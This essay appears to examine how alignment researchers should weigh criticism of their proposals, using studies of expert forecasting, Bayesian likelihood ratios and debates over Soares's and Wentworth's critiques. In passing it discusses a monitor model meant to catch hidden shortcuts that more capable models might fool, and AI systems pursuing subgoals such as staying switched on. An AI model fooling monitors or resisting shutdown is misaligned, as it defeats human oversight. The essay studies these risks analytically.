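Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true. Something similar can happen to a senior researcher whose students drop any idea that gets a shrug. The idea produces nothing because nobody pursues it, and this seems to confirm the researcher's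 judgment.

Alignment work involves several kinds of judgement, and they don't meet the conditions equally well. These are rough assessments:

| Judgement | Regular patterns? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Will this experiment give a clear result? | Yes, many experiments resemble one another | Hours to days |
| Will this way of monitoring a model beat a simpler one today? | Partly, though the models keep changing | Weeks to months |
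| Will this theory lead to a useful theorem? | Partly | Fairly quick on whether the theorem is true, slow on whether it is useful |
| Will this method still work on models far more capable than today's? | Nobody knows | None yet |
| Will reviewers and funders like it? | Yes | Months, and fairly clear |

The second-reader proposal depends on at least two of these. One is whether the training reduces hidden shortcuts in today's coding assistants, and someone who has built a few monitoring systems might well have good instincts about that. Another is whether it would still work on models able to fool the reader, which no one has any practice judging. A person who says only "unpromising" could be doubting either one.

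Even for the first question, researchers get little practice. A researcher who follows three projects a year to the end sees sixty outcomes in twenty years, while a keen chess player can play sixty games in a week.

### Testing experts on which idea will win

Wen and colleagues also tested people, recruiting 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. They chose 45 pairs of ideas across five topics and assigned five researchers to each topic. For each pair, the researchers read descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and predicted which had done better on a set of benchmarks.

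The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Using only the best-scoring expert on each topic gave 60.0%. The trained model, which could also look up older papers, got 64.4%.

There are several reasons to think this undersells the experts:

- With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the majority's true accuracy could be a little over 60%. The model beat the majority vote by only seven pairs.
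- The experts spent an average of 9.1 minutes on each judgement.
- Wen and colleagues describe these pairs as challenging, and the model also did worse on them than on the full set, where it got 77%.
- Every method had already made it into a published paper. Senior researchers may be much better at spotting ideas that would never get that far, and the test didn't include any.

The 60.0% figure overstates the best experts' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using the same pairs they then scored. If five people answered nine pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest would average about 69% correct. So the result gives no sign that even the best experts had any skill at this task. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Each agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five coin-tossers would agree with their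 own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority.

Style may be part of the problem. On pairs where the more mathematical idea had lost, the experts often picked it anyway.

A judge's accuracy at picking the better of two methods can be converted into a likelihood ratio. Suppose an author favors one method and a judge prefers the other. If the judge is right 60% of the time, whichever method is better, the likelihood ratio for the author's method being better is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

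| Judge who prefers the other method | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Author starts at 50% | Author starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% | 1.05 | 51% | 71% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | 0.67 | 40% | 61% |
| Trained model, same 45 pairs | 64.4% | 0.55 | 36% | 56% |
| Trained model, all 1,585 pairs | 77% | 0.30 | 23% | 41% |

These numbers give little support to the view that an expert's unexplained preference should count for much. Read literally, the first row implies that an author who hears that the experts prefer a rival method should become very slightly more confident, though the sample doesn't justify reading it that literally.

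### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

Published papers are a filtered sample, so it helps to track ideas from before they were carried out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, started with 43 NLP ideas that reviewers had already scored, 19 from human researchers and 24 from a language model. They assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and then wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

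If the first reviewers had good taste, the ideas they scored highly should have done better after execution. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship:

| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

These correlations are all weak, and several are negative. They are also imprecise. With 19 projects, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later scores also came from reviewers, whose disagreements would hide some of any real relationship. All the ideas concerned prompting, meaning ways of wording instructions to a language model, so they may not be much like a two-year research agenda.

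The reviewers' most obvious mistake was too much enthusiasm. The average overall score for the AI ideas fell from 5.4 out of 10 before execution to 3.4 afterwards, while the average for the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments and found that those who scored the ideas before execution had often assumed the method would work and asked only whether that would be interesting. One of them admitted the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". The reviewers who saw the results noticed missing comparisons, badly chosen metrics and high costs. An author who discounts unexplained dismissals should therefore discount unexplained praise as well.

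### Judging safety proposals

In both of those studies, researchers could run an experiment and see who was right. That isn't possible yet for many alignment proposals, so the best available evidence is whether experienced people agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. They scored 135 safety proposals written by a language model, with four researchers scoring each one. Pairs then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

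When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other discussion pair agreed 53% of the time, which is roughly chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements the researcher held with strong confidence, and stayed around or below chance for the rest.

Agreement doesn't show that anyone was right, but it does limit how often they can have been. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two equally skilled judges are each right with probability *a*. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

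agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

For 53% agreement, *a*, each judge's accuracy, is about 62%. If the judges share some blind spots, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, so 62% is closer to a ceiling than an estimate. A judge who is right 62% of the time gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. For the confident judgements after discussion, the same formula gives a ceiling of 80% and a ratio of 0.25, though both come from only 65 comparisons.

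One reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. That's a fair complaint about the benchmark, but ten minutes is also a realistic amount of time for a busy person to spend on somebody else's idea, and quite a bit more than the senior researcher spent over lunch.

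Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. So about a third of the disagreements had nothing to do with taste. An author who receives only a low score can't tell whether the reviewer drew on deep experience or misread the proposal.

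### Will it work, or will people like it?

A critic who calls an idea "unpromising" may be predicting that it won't work or that other researchers won't want it. People who sit on committees get far more practice at the second kind of prediction. By late 2026, several groups had tried to measure the taste of AI systems, and some of their benchmarks test only whether a judge can predict what a community will choose.

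Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced published papers to a research question and a theory, and asked judges which of four tiers of journal prestige each paper had appeared in. In management research, 48 editors and editorial board members took part. Excluding ties, their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A small model trained on past publications reached 59.2%.

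The editors clearly beat chance, which Wen's experts didn't. The comparison is loose because the fields and tasks are so different, but we would expect this result from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since editors see the outcomes of many submissions. Individual raters still agreed barely more than chance. Gong and colleagues call the journal tier a proxy for quality, not a measure of it.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also measure resemblance to a community. They gave six language models the literature up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared the proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models' proposals matched the human papers' ideas only about 18% as well as the human papers matched each other.

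A low score here is not clear evidence of bad taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, yet its proposals got the lowest ratings from reviewers who didn't know which documents came from AI. However, the reviewers also gave AI proposals with no human counterpart a lower chance of success than those with one, at 47 against 54 out of 100. Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. They may be right, but nobody carried out the proposals, so the inference rests on the same kind of first impression that did badly in the study by Si and colleagues.

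Predicting what works is a different exercise, which *TasteVal* (2026) includes in its measure of taste because a researcher who can foresee a result doesn't have to run the experiment. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read seven new NLP papers and propose 415 small experiments. The models estimated each experiment's probability of passing a threshold they had set, and ranked the experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, so a low ranking couldn't prevent an experiment from being tested.

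The forecasts had some skill. Their average squared error was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the usual success rate. The rankings were less impressive. A model's first choice matched the AI auditors' favorite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. Kanke had no human judges for comparison, so the study can't show whether a senior researcher would have done better.

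### "Fake or pointless": the 2021 exchange

Some dismissals cover a whole field. In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to write about alignment, said that, with a few exceptions, the field's work seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that if Yudkowsky could see what was wrong with people's approaches, a verdict like this gave them no way to fix it. He called this a "massive missed opportunity". Other researchers had written to Shimi that they too felt their results had been dismissed without a comment. Shimi suspected that Yudkowsky was generalising from a few posts. Yudkowsky had explained at length elsewhere why he expected alignment to be hard, but the remark didn't connect those reasons to anyone's project.

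When asked for examples of promising work, Shimi listed five. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that Yudkowsky liked a good deal of the list. Yudkowsky had asked Bensinger to publicise one of the posts and had named two of the researchers as doing unusually good work, and a third worked at MIRI. The two sides nearly agreed on how the work ranked, but disagreed about whether the best of it came anywhere near to preventing a catastrophe.

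Shimi said this changed how he understood the remark. He had thought it meant that the work had no value and that the people doing it were only pretending to care. He now took it to mean that the work might be interesting but didn't bring a solution significantly closer. Another commenter, who didn't particularly agree with Shimi, said it wasn't surprising that someone could honestly get Shimi's first impression from MIRI's public statements.

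If the remark means that a researcher's project is worthless, almost anything else would be a better use of their time. If it means that the whole field isn't doing enough, it gives no reason to switch to a rival project, though it might be a reason to look for a much more ambitious idea or to work on something other than alignment research. The exceptions Yudkowsky named were more useful than his general verdict, as with any critic who rejects nearly everything.

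### Merkle's puzzles

In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had to propose a project for a computer security course. He suggested a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listened to every message. The instructor preferred Merkle's other suggestion and said the description of this one was "muddled terribly". Merkle dropped the course and kept working on the idea.

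With round numbers, the method goes like this:

1. Alice makes a million puzzles. Each one contains a serial number and a secret key, and takes about a million steps to solve.
2. She sends all of them to Bob, who picks one at random and solves it.
3. Bob sends the serial number back openly. Alice looks it up, and now they both have the key.

The eavesdropper sees the serial number but doesn't know which puzzle it came from, so has to solve puzzles until one reveals that number. On average that takes half a million puzzles at a million steps each, or 500 billion steps. Alice and Bob need only about a million steps each.

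In 1975, Merkle submitted a paper on secure communication over insecure channels to *Communications of the ACM*. The editor rejected it on the advice of a cryptography expert, who wrote that it was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". That was an accurate description of the field at the time, but it gave Merkle no information about whether his method worked.

People who retell this story often leave out the referee's reason. The referee wrote that experience showed it was "extremely dangerous to transmit key information in the clear". This objection was specific but mistaken. The rule was a good one for the systems the referee knew, where anyone who intercepted the key could read the messages. Merkle's method sends the keys inside puzzles, and its security comes from the amount of work needed to find the right puzzle. Anyone could have tested the objection by doing the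 multiplication above.

A better objection to Merkle's scheme was that the eavesdropper's work grows only as the square of Alice and Bob's, which is too small an advantage for most practical purposes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method with a far larger advantage, and much of the internet's security came to depend on methods of that kind. The journal finally printed Merkle's paper in 1978.

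The examples of Merkle and Polanyi don't justify ignoring this sort of reaction altogether, because people rarely write about ideas that experts dismissed and that then didn't work. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *Research Taste Exercises*, comes close to recommending that researchers ignore it. He reported that most of his research mistakes came from listening to respected mentors, and that most of his best work began as something everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias.

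### How far to move

The studies above suggest a likelihood ratio between 0.6 and 1 for an experienced researcher's quick, unexplained "unpromising" on a question that experiments on current models can answer. This is a guess, since none of the studies tested exactly this. An author who gave the second-reader proposal a 10% chance would end up between 6% and 10%. The ratio is probably very close to 1 when the question is whether the method would work for models far more capable than today's, because nobody has had the feedback that would make their intuition reliable.

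Some individuals will be much better than that, and an author can sometimes find out who they are. Suppose the senior researcher has commented on 40 past projects that people went ahead with anyway. Ten worked, and the researcher had called four of those unpromising. Thirty failed, and the researcher had called 24 of those unpromising. The ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which would lower the proposal's chance of success from 10% to about 5%. With only ten successes to count, the ratio could easily have come out at 0.75, but even a rough record is better evidence than seniority.

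If there is no record, Olah's rating exercise provides part of the same information in a few minutes. The author can ask the senior researcher to rate the second-reader proposal alongside nine other ideas. If nearly all of them get a 2 or a 3, a 3 for this one means little. If the ratings run from 2 to 9 and this one gets the 2, the researcher at least thinks it is worse than the alternatives, and the author has a reason to ask why.

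## Whether the critic studied the proposal

The senior researcher who called the second-reader proposal unpromising had heard about it over lunch. Most authors would take the same judgment much more seriously from someone who had spent a week on the proposal, but whether they should depends on what that critic did during the week.

| How far the critic went | For the second-reader proposal | What can still go wrong |
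|---|---|---|
| Heard a summary | Knows that one copy of a model checks another | The critic may be picturing a different proposal |
| Read it | Knows that the lists also feed into training | The critic may have skipped the assumption that matters |
| Can restate the argument | Explains why shorter lists are supposed to mean fewer hidden shortcuts | The critic may accept a claim that nobody has tested |
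| Reworked it | Has trained a small model this way and inspected its work by hand | The critic's own version may contain a bug |

A critic who has studied a proposal can at least restate its argument. The author can check by asking the critic to explain the proposal before saying what's wrong with it. This takes two minutes, and the author learns more from it than from asking how long the critic spent reading.

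### What study adds

People who misunderstand a proposal tend to reject it whether or not it's good. Suppose that critics who understand a proposal reject 80% of bad ones and 30% of good ones, while critics who misunderstand it reject 90% of both. If the critic always understands, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, and lowers a 10% probability that the proposal is good to 4%. If the critic misunderstands half the time, the ratio is 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71, and the probability falls from 10% to 7%.

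Critics who look harder also find more. In these invented figures, every critic reports a serious flaw ten times as often in bad proposals as in good ones, but they differ in how often they find one:

| Critic | Reports a flaw in bad proposals | In good proposals | Chance the proposal is good (from 10%) after a flaw | After no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skims it | 5% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| Reads it carefully | 30% | 3% | 1% | 13% |
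| Reworks it | 70% | 7% | 1% | 26% |

Under these figures, a flaw counts the same no matter who reports it, which is roughly right for a specific objection because the author can check it. Even if the forum commenter read only a summary of the second-reader proposal, the training still rewards hiding shortcuts.

The critics differ much more in what the author learns when they find nothing. Out of 1,000 proposals, a critic who reworks them all finds no serious flaw in 93 of the 100 good ones and 270 of the 900 bad ones, so 26% of the proposals that pass are good. A critic who skims finds no flaw in nearly all of them, so the author learns very little from that result. Authors rarely get this kind of evidence because people who find nothing wrong seldom tell them. It's worth asking anyone who has studied a proposal what they tried to break and couldn't.

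### What peer review shows

In 2015 Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero published a study of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published somewhere. The three journals had rejected the 14 that became the most cited, and editors had rejected 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

Even so, the editors' quick judgements showed some skill. The papers they rejected without review later got fewer citations, on average, than the ones they sent to reviewers and then rejected. But citations are only a rough measure of quality, and as with refused grants, so many rejections are bound to include some good work. An author whose paper is rejected within a few days should lower their opinion of it slightly, but shouldn't conclude that anyone has found a problem.

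Knowing the area well can also make a critic harsher. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. Perhaps experts notice more problems in work they know well and don't allow for the problems they miss in less familiar work. If so, their scores may be too low even if all their objections are correct.

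Danielle Li (2017) found the opposite bias in about 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers favored applicants whose work was related to their own, but they were also better at judging the quality of those applications, and this benefit slightly outweighed the bias. The two results may differ because Li counted reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's earlier work, so those reviewers probably knew whose application they were reading. Whichever way a critic is biased, it helps to know how they score other proposals in the area.

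### Rejecting a proposal without reading it

Nobody has to study a perpetual-motion machine to know that it won't work, which is a good argument against requiring critics to study a proposal. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines, or attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect the angle. The academy was right, though it was relying mostly on a long record of failure. Physicists didn't formulate the conservation of energy as a general law until the 1840s, and nobody proved that squaring the circle was impossible until 1882.

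A general defeater of this sort justifies rejecting a proposal unread if three things are true:

- The principle is well established.
- The proposal falls under it.
- The proposal doesn't already contain an answer to it.

People usually argue about whether the principle is true, but it's easy to go wrong on the other two. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can trisect every angle, but the ancient Greeks knew how to do it with two marks on the straightedge. So a mathematician who receives a letter about trisecting angles can't reject it from the title, but only has to read far enough to see which tools it uses.

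Merkle's referee, for instance, overlooked an answer that was already in the proposal.

Small doubts about each condition add up. A critic who is 99% sure of each can be 97% sure that the defeater rules out the proposal, but one who is 80% sure of each can be only about 51% sure. Perpetual motion is a good example because the doubts there are tiny, but alignment has few principles nearly as secure as the conservation of energy.

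### Soares's survey of alignment plans

In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, went through more than a dozen alignment plans and raised much the same objection to nearly all of them. He expects AI systems to take a "sharp left turn" at some point, when their abilities start to work far outside the situations they were trained on but the properties that made them behave well don't carry over. He compares them to humans, who invented birth control even though natural selection had shaped them to pass on their genes.

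For each plan, Soares asked whether it would help with this problem if it succeeded on its own terms. A footnote gives the tally:

- About three approaches with support from MIRI were trying to solve part of the problem.
- Natural abstractions, a research agenda described below, might help if it went much better than he expected. So might very ambitious interpretability, which means working out what is going on inside a model.
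- Two approaches, including interpretability as people were then doing it, might add a little safety if other research solved the main problem.
- At least nine approaches assumed the problem away or hoped to avoid it.

One of those nine, Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), resembles the second-reader proposal in that it trains a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares objected that an AI's new abilities might not come from training, much as human technology came from culture and not from genes, so further training might not be able to correct them quickly. The reporting system might also stop understanding the first system's concepts. If it did still understand them, it would have to be very capable itself, and somebody would have to make sure it reported honestly. That last point also applies to the second-reader proposal, which is invented, so Soares had never heard of it.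 A general defeater can therefore be useful to an author even when the critic knows nothing about the proposal.

Soares was unusually open about how well he knew the plans. He wrote that he was probably misunderstanding them in important ways, and that he might not understand one of them yet. Most of the survey consists of dialogues with imaginary versions of the people who proposed the plans. He had shown a few dialogues to the people concerned, but didn't check most of them this way because it was slowing him down. The section on Stuart Armstrong's work quotes Armstrong because Soares couldn't work out Armstrong's views from his published work.

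The replies covered all three conditions. Several researchers doubted the principle. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Rohin Shah thought a sharp left turn was unlikely and had found it hard to understand why Soares expected one. Paul Christiano, who led the work on ELK, wanted to see many plausible approaches fail concretely before treating the sharp left turn as the common factor in their failures.

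Others said that Soares had faulted their work for failing at something it didn't attempt. He had described truthful AI as a plan that completely missed the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that it had never been an attempt to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped it would leave society better placed to tackle such problems, and bring in people who wouldn't otherwise work on them. He accepted that Soares could blame him for choosing to work on something else, but rejected "the charge of missing the point". The truthful AI paper's appendix on alignment had already said that truthfulness wouldn't sidestep the known difficulties, as its main author pointed out.

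Armstrong thought Soares had focused on a minor part of Armstrong's method, in which the AI asks people to label ambiguous cases. The main idea was for an AI to generate several candidate goals that fit its training and then choose among them carefully. Someone who worked on ELK said the survey also described ELK inaccurately.

One reader praised Soares for engaging with so many other people's plans, which is rare. Another said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases. Both reactions seem reasonable. The survey clearly explains one problem that authors should check their plans for, but it is much less reliable as a judgment of any particular plan.

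Suppose the researcher behind the second-reader proposal gives it a 10% chance of working, without having considered a sharp left turn, and accepts that it would fail if one happened. That chance should fall to 8% if the researcher adopts Ngo's 20% estimate for a sharp left turn, and to 1% if the researcher is 90% sure of one. Almost all of the difference comes from the forecast of a sharp left turn, which a critic wouldn't improve by spending more time reading the proposal.

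### Defeaters or blanket dismissal?

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published a much broader attack, *The Field of AI Alignment*. It compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and gets some small results. He stays, and funders keep paying him. Over time, Wentworth argues, the field fills up with people like Bob.

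Wentworth admits that the same thing would happen if Bob's problem were the right one to work on. So the story can explain how a field might come to neglect its hardest problems, but it isn't evidence that this one has. Wentworth asks readers to take that claim as given, because arguing against each researcher's reasons would take hundreds of pages, and he apologises for how unfair this is. He links instead to a series of his own and to Soares's survey, in which Soares warns that he has probably misunderstood the plans.

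He also argued that people who flinch away from a hard problem will always find some rationalisation, and will find another if someone talks them out of the first. Some people no doubt do this, but a researcher with a good reason for working on an easier problem would look the same from outside, so a critic can't use this claim to tell them apart.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel accused Wentworth of "unfair and uninformed dismissal". He had helped organize ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had singled out for praise, so he wasn't defending his own work. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns but listed mainstream work he thought valuable, including debate and demonstrations of dangerous behavior that influence policy. He also worried that such attacks would make it harder to win support for theoretical research.

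Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, described someone who sees specific problems that will defeat the whole effort and finds some other researchers who agree. This person explains the problems to tens or hundreds of newcomers, but nearly all of the newcomers carry on as before. Benson-Tilsen asked what the person should do then. Gietelink Oldenziel asked why he was so confident that these problems would defeat the effort, and said that people in the fields he was criticising understood the issue very well. Benson-Tilsen said he didn't believe that, based on his conversations with them and the research they chose.

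Part of this was a misunderstanding. Another commenter explained that a defeater, in this sense, is a problem that somebody has to solve before anyone can align very powerful systems, which doesn't make all other work useless. Benson-Tilsen was mostly complaining about what the field leaves undone, but Gietelink Oldenziel heard a claim that particular projects were worthless. Yudkowsky's verdict in 2021 had caused the same confusion.

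Benson-Tilsen argued persuasively that a critic doesn't have to study every plan of a certain kind if one problem really would sink them all. One reader also pointed out that Wentworth's refusal to argue the case doesn't show that he had no case. But Gietelink Oldenziel was more persuasive about what recipients could do with the criticism. A researcher who works on debate learns from Wentworth's post that he thinks the work is useless, but has to look elsewhere for his reason and then work out whether it applies.

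Later reviews of the post were just as divided. One reviewer said it was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. This reviewer also thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible, because people were working on problems they could make progress on. Another found the account of flinching insightful but thought researchers could do great work by following a well-developed curiosity, without aiming straight at the main problem.

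### Close study of natural abstractions

Wentworth's own research has had much more careful critics. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds, including AI systems, tend to summarise the world with the same concepts. A mouse running from a cat has to track where the cat is going, but not how each hair moves, because the hairs have no effect that the mouse could predict. If the hypothesis is right, people might be able to find familiar concepts inside an AI and use them to understand or direct it.

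Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, divided the hypothesis into nine smaller claims, wrote full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched, and checked their understanding with him in person. They then identified several gaps:

- **Infinite limits.** One theorem says that as information passes along an endless chain, each piece of it either survives perfectly or disappears. But most useful concepts only matter over limited distances. The speed of a gear matters to somebody standing next to it and makes no difference in another galaxy.
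- **Choice of variables.** Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each one's position then tells you something about the other's, and the theory treats this shared information as an abstraction. If you describe the same particles by their center of mass and the distance between them, the shared information disappears.
- **Encoding.** If you scramble a message with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, the theory still counts all of its information as present. Two minds could therefore share an abstraction in the theory's sense without being able to translate it.
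- **Overstatement.** Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that a small summary captures what matters far away, but the theorems didn't address the size of the summary.
- **Few experiments.** Nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, there had been no major test of what he himself considered mainly an empirical claim.

Wentworth agreed completely with his critics about infinite limits and encoding, and said he had been working on both for a month or two. He admitted he had been overexcited when he wrote "basically proven". He defended his choice of variables by arguing that physical influence is local, which gives any mind a natural way to divide up the world. One critic wasn't convinced, because physicists often describe a large group of particles by its center of mass. Wentworth also thought that formalising an idea too early could lock in the wrong version, while his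 critics thought more precision would get him to the right answer sooner.

Wentworth spent the next two years, 2023 and 2024, mostly on the first of these gaps, according to *The Plan*, his yearly update. He worked on "natural latents", a version of the theory designed to work with approximations. The temperature of a gas is an example. Once you know the temperature, examining one part of the gas won't help you predict a distant part, and you can estimate the temperature from either part alone. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell show that conditions of this sort are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's concepts can be translated into another's, though the agents still have to work out which words refer to which parts of the world.

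Wentworth had already started this change of direction before the critique, so the critique doesn't get credit for it. It was still good evidence for him that careful readers ran into the same problems, and it gave everyone else an accurate account of what he had proved. The two theorems also remained valid when written out in full, which counts in his favor.

Soares also studied the same work closely, including during a cross-country trip with Wentworth that took about 36 hours. In his general survey, he had said only that he had doubts about natural abstractions. In his 2023 review, he explained that he got stuck on a theorem that needed infinitely many variables, because real things such as windows are finite in number. He still hoped somebody would fix it, because he had once pursued a similar idea himself.

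One of the three people who wrote the 2023 critique later stood by its objections but regretted not making it clearer that they had been far less optimistic than Wentworth. A reader could work through all the detailed points without noticing this. Anyone who receives a long list of objections from an engaged critic should probably also ask how promising the critic thinks the proposal is as a whole.

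### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, was deciding whether to fund MIRI, whose research was too unusual for Open Philanthropy's staff to judge. It asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review several of MIRI's papers. The reviewers were not impressed. Open Philanthropy summed up one discussion among its advisers by comparing the work to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Most of the advisers also doubted that the research would do much to reduce risk. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, but noted that it had strong reservations.

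A year later, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because of a very positive review of MIRI's newer paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety, and was more enthusiastic than any similar researcher it had previously found.

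The funder remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but became more confident that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable. It didn't decide that the earlier reviewers had been wrong. The new review was about a different paper, and the 2016 reviews were still evidence about the papers they covered. They had always been weaker evidence about what MIRI might do next.

These reviewers and the critics of natural abstractions had all studied the work they criticized, but they provided different kinds of information. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave Wentworth a list of problems he could work on. The reviewers' comparison with a graduate student was useful to Open Philanthropy in deciding whether to fund MIRI, but it gave MIRI's researchers much less to fix.

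### Who chooses to study a proposal

Most people who might criticise alignment research don't know it well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, about 9% of whom were safety researchers. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The survey also found that 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

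People who knew the concepts were also more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. That's plausible for the off switch, because even if you read only a little of the literature, you find difficulties that most people wouldn't think of.

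But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field also gave each participant one of four short passages at random. These barely changed anyone's views, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

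The same problem affects individual proposals. The people who study one most closely are often those who liked the idea from the start, and those who lose interest usually just leave. Attention to natural abstractions seems to have declined since 2023. The critic who looked back on the 2023 critique wondered whether many people had become pessimistic without saying so, although other directions had also become more exciting. The *Natural abstractions* entry in one overview of alignment research estimates that one to ten full-time-equivalent people work on it. If they all think it's promising, that is very little evidence that it is, because they wouldn't be working on it otherwise.

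The effect can be large. Suppose that after studying a proposal, 30% of experts would like it if it's good and 10% if it's bad. If the author picks one expert in advance and that expert likes it, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a 10% chance that the proposal is good rises to 25%. Now suppose ten experts study it separately and the author hears only that at least one of them liked it. That would happen for 97% of good proposals and 65% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the chance rises only to 14%.

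The same goes for a single harsh verdict on a proposal that hundreds of people have read. But criticism deserves extra weight when the critic engaged with the idea, wanted it to work, and was disappointed, as Soares was with parts of Wentworth's mathematics.

Open Philanthropy avoided some of this in 2016 by choosing the papers and the reviewers itself. Two researchers without a budget can do something similar by agreeing to spend two days on each other's proposals and to report whatever they find, even if they find nothing wrong.

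## When independent critics agree

In the opening example, theorists and experimentalists both wrote that the second-reader proposal would miss deliberate concealment. If each group worked this out independently, the author has two pieces of evidence. If one group read the other's post and agreed with it, or if both had read the forum comment, the author may have little more than one piece.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a second opinion adds anything. He considered a layperson who hears two experts disagree and is tempted to side with the one who has more supporters. If one expert is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, the followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

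For two critics who both reject a proposal, Goldman's argument comes to this:

combined likelihood ratio = ratio for the first critic × P(second rejects, given that the first did and the proposal is good) / P(second rejects, given that the first did and the proposal is bad)

If the second critic always follows the first, both probabilities in the fraction are 1, so the second rejection changes nothing. It also changes nothing if the second critic follows the first only 80% of the time, or 40%, provided the rate is the same for good and bad proposals. Goldman calls such a critic a "non-discriminating reflector". A second critic's agreement adds weight only if they are more likely to agree when the proposal is bad than when it is good.

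### Three critics

Suppose three critics each reject 40% of good proposals and 80% of bad ones, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 0.5. All three reject a proposal that had a 10% chance of being good. Of 1,000 such proposals, 100 are good and 900 are bad:

| How the second and third critics decide | Good proposals that all three reject | Bad proposals that all three reject | Chance that a rejected proposal is good |
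|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges alone | 6 | 461 | 1.4% |
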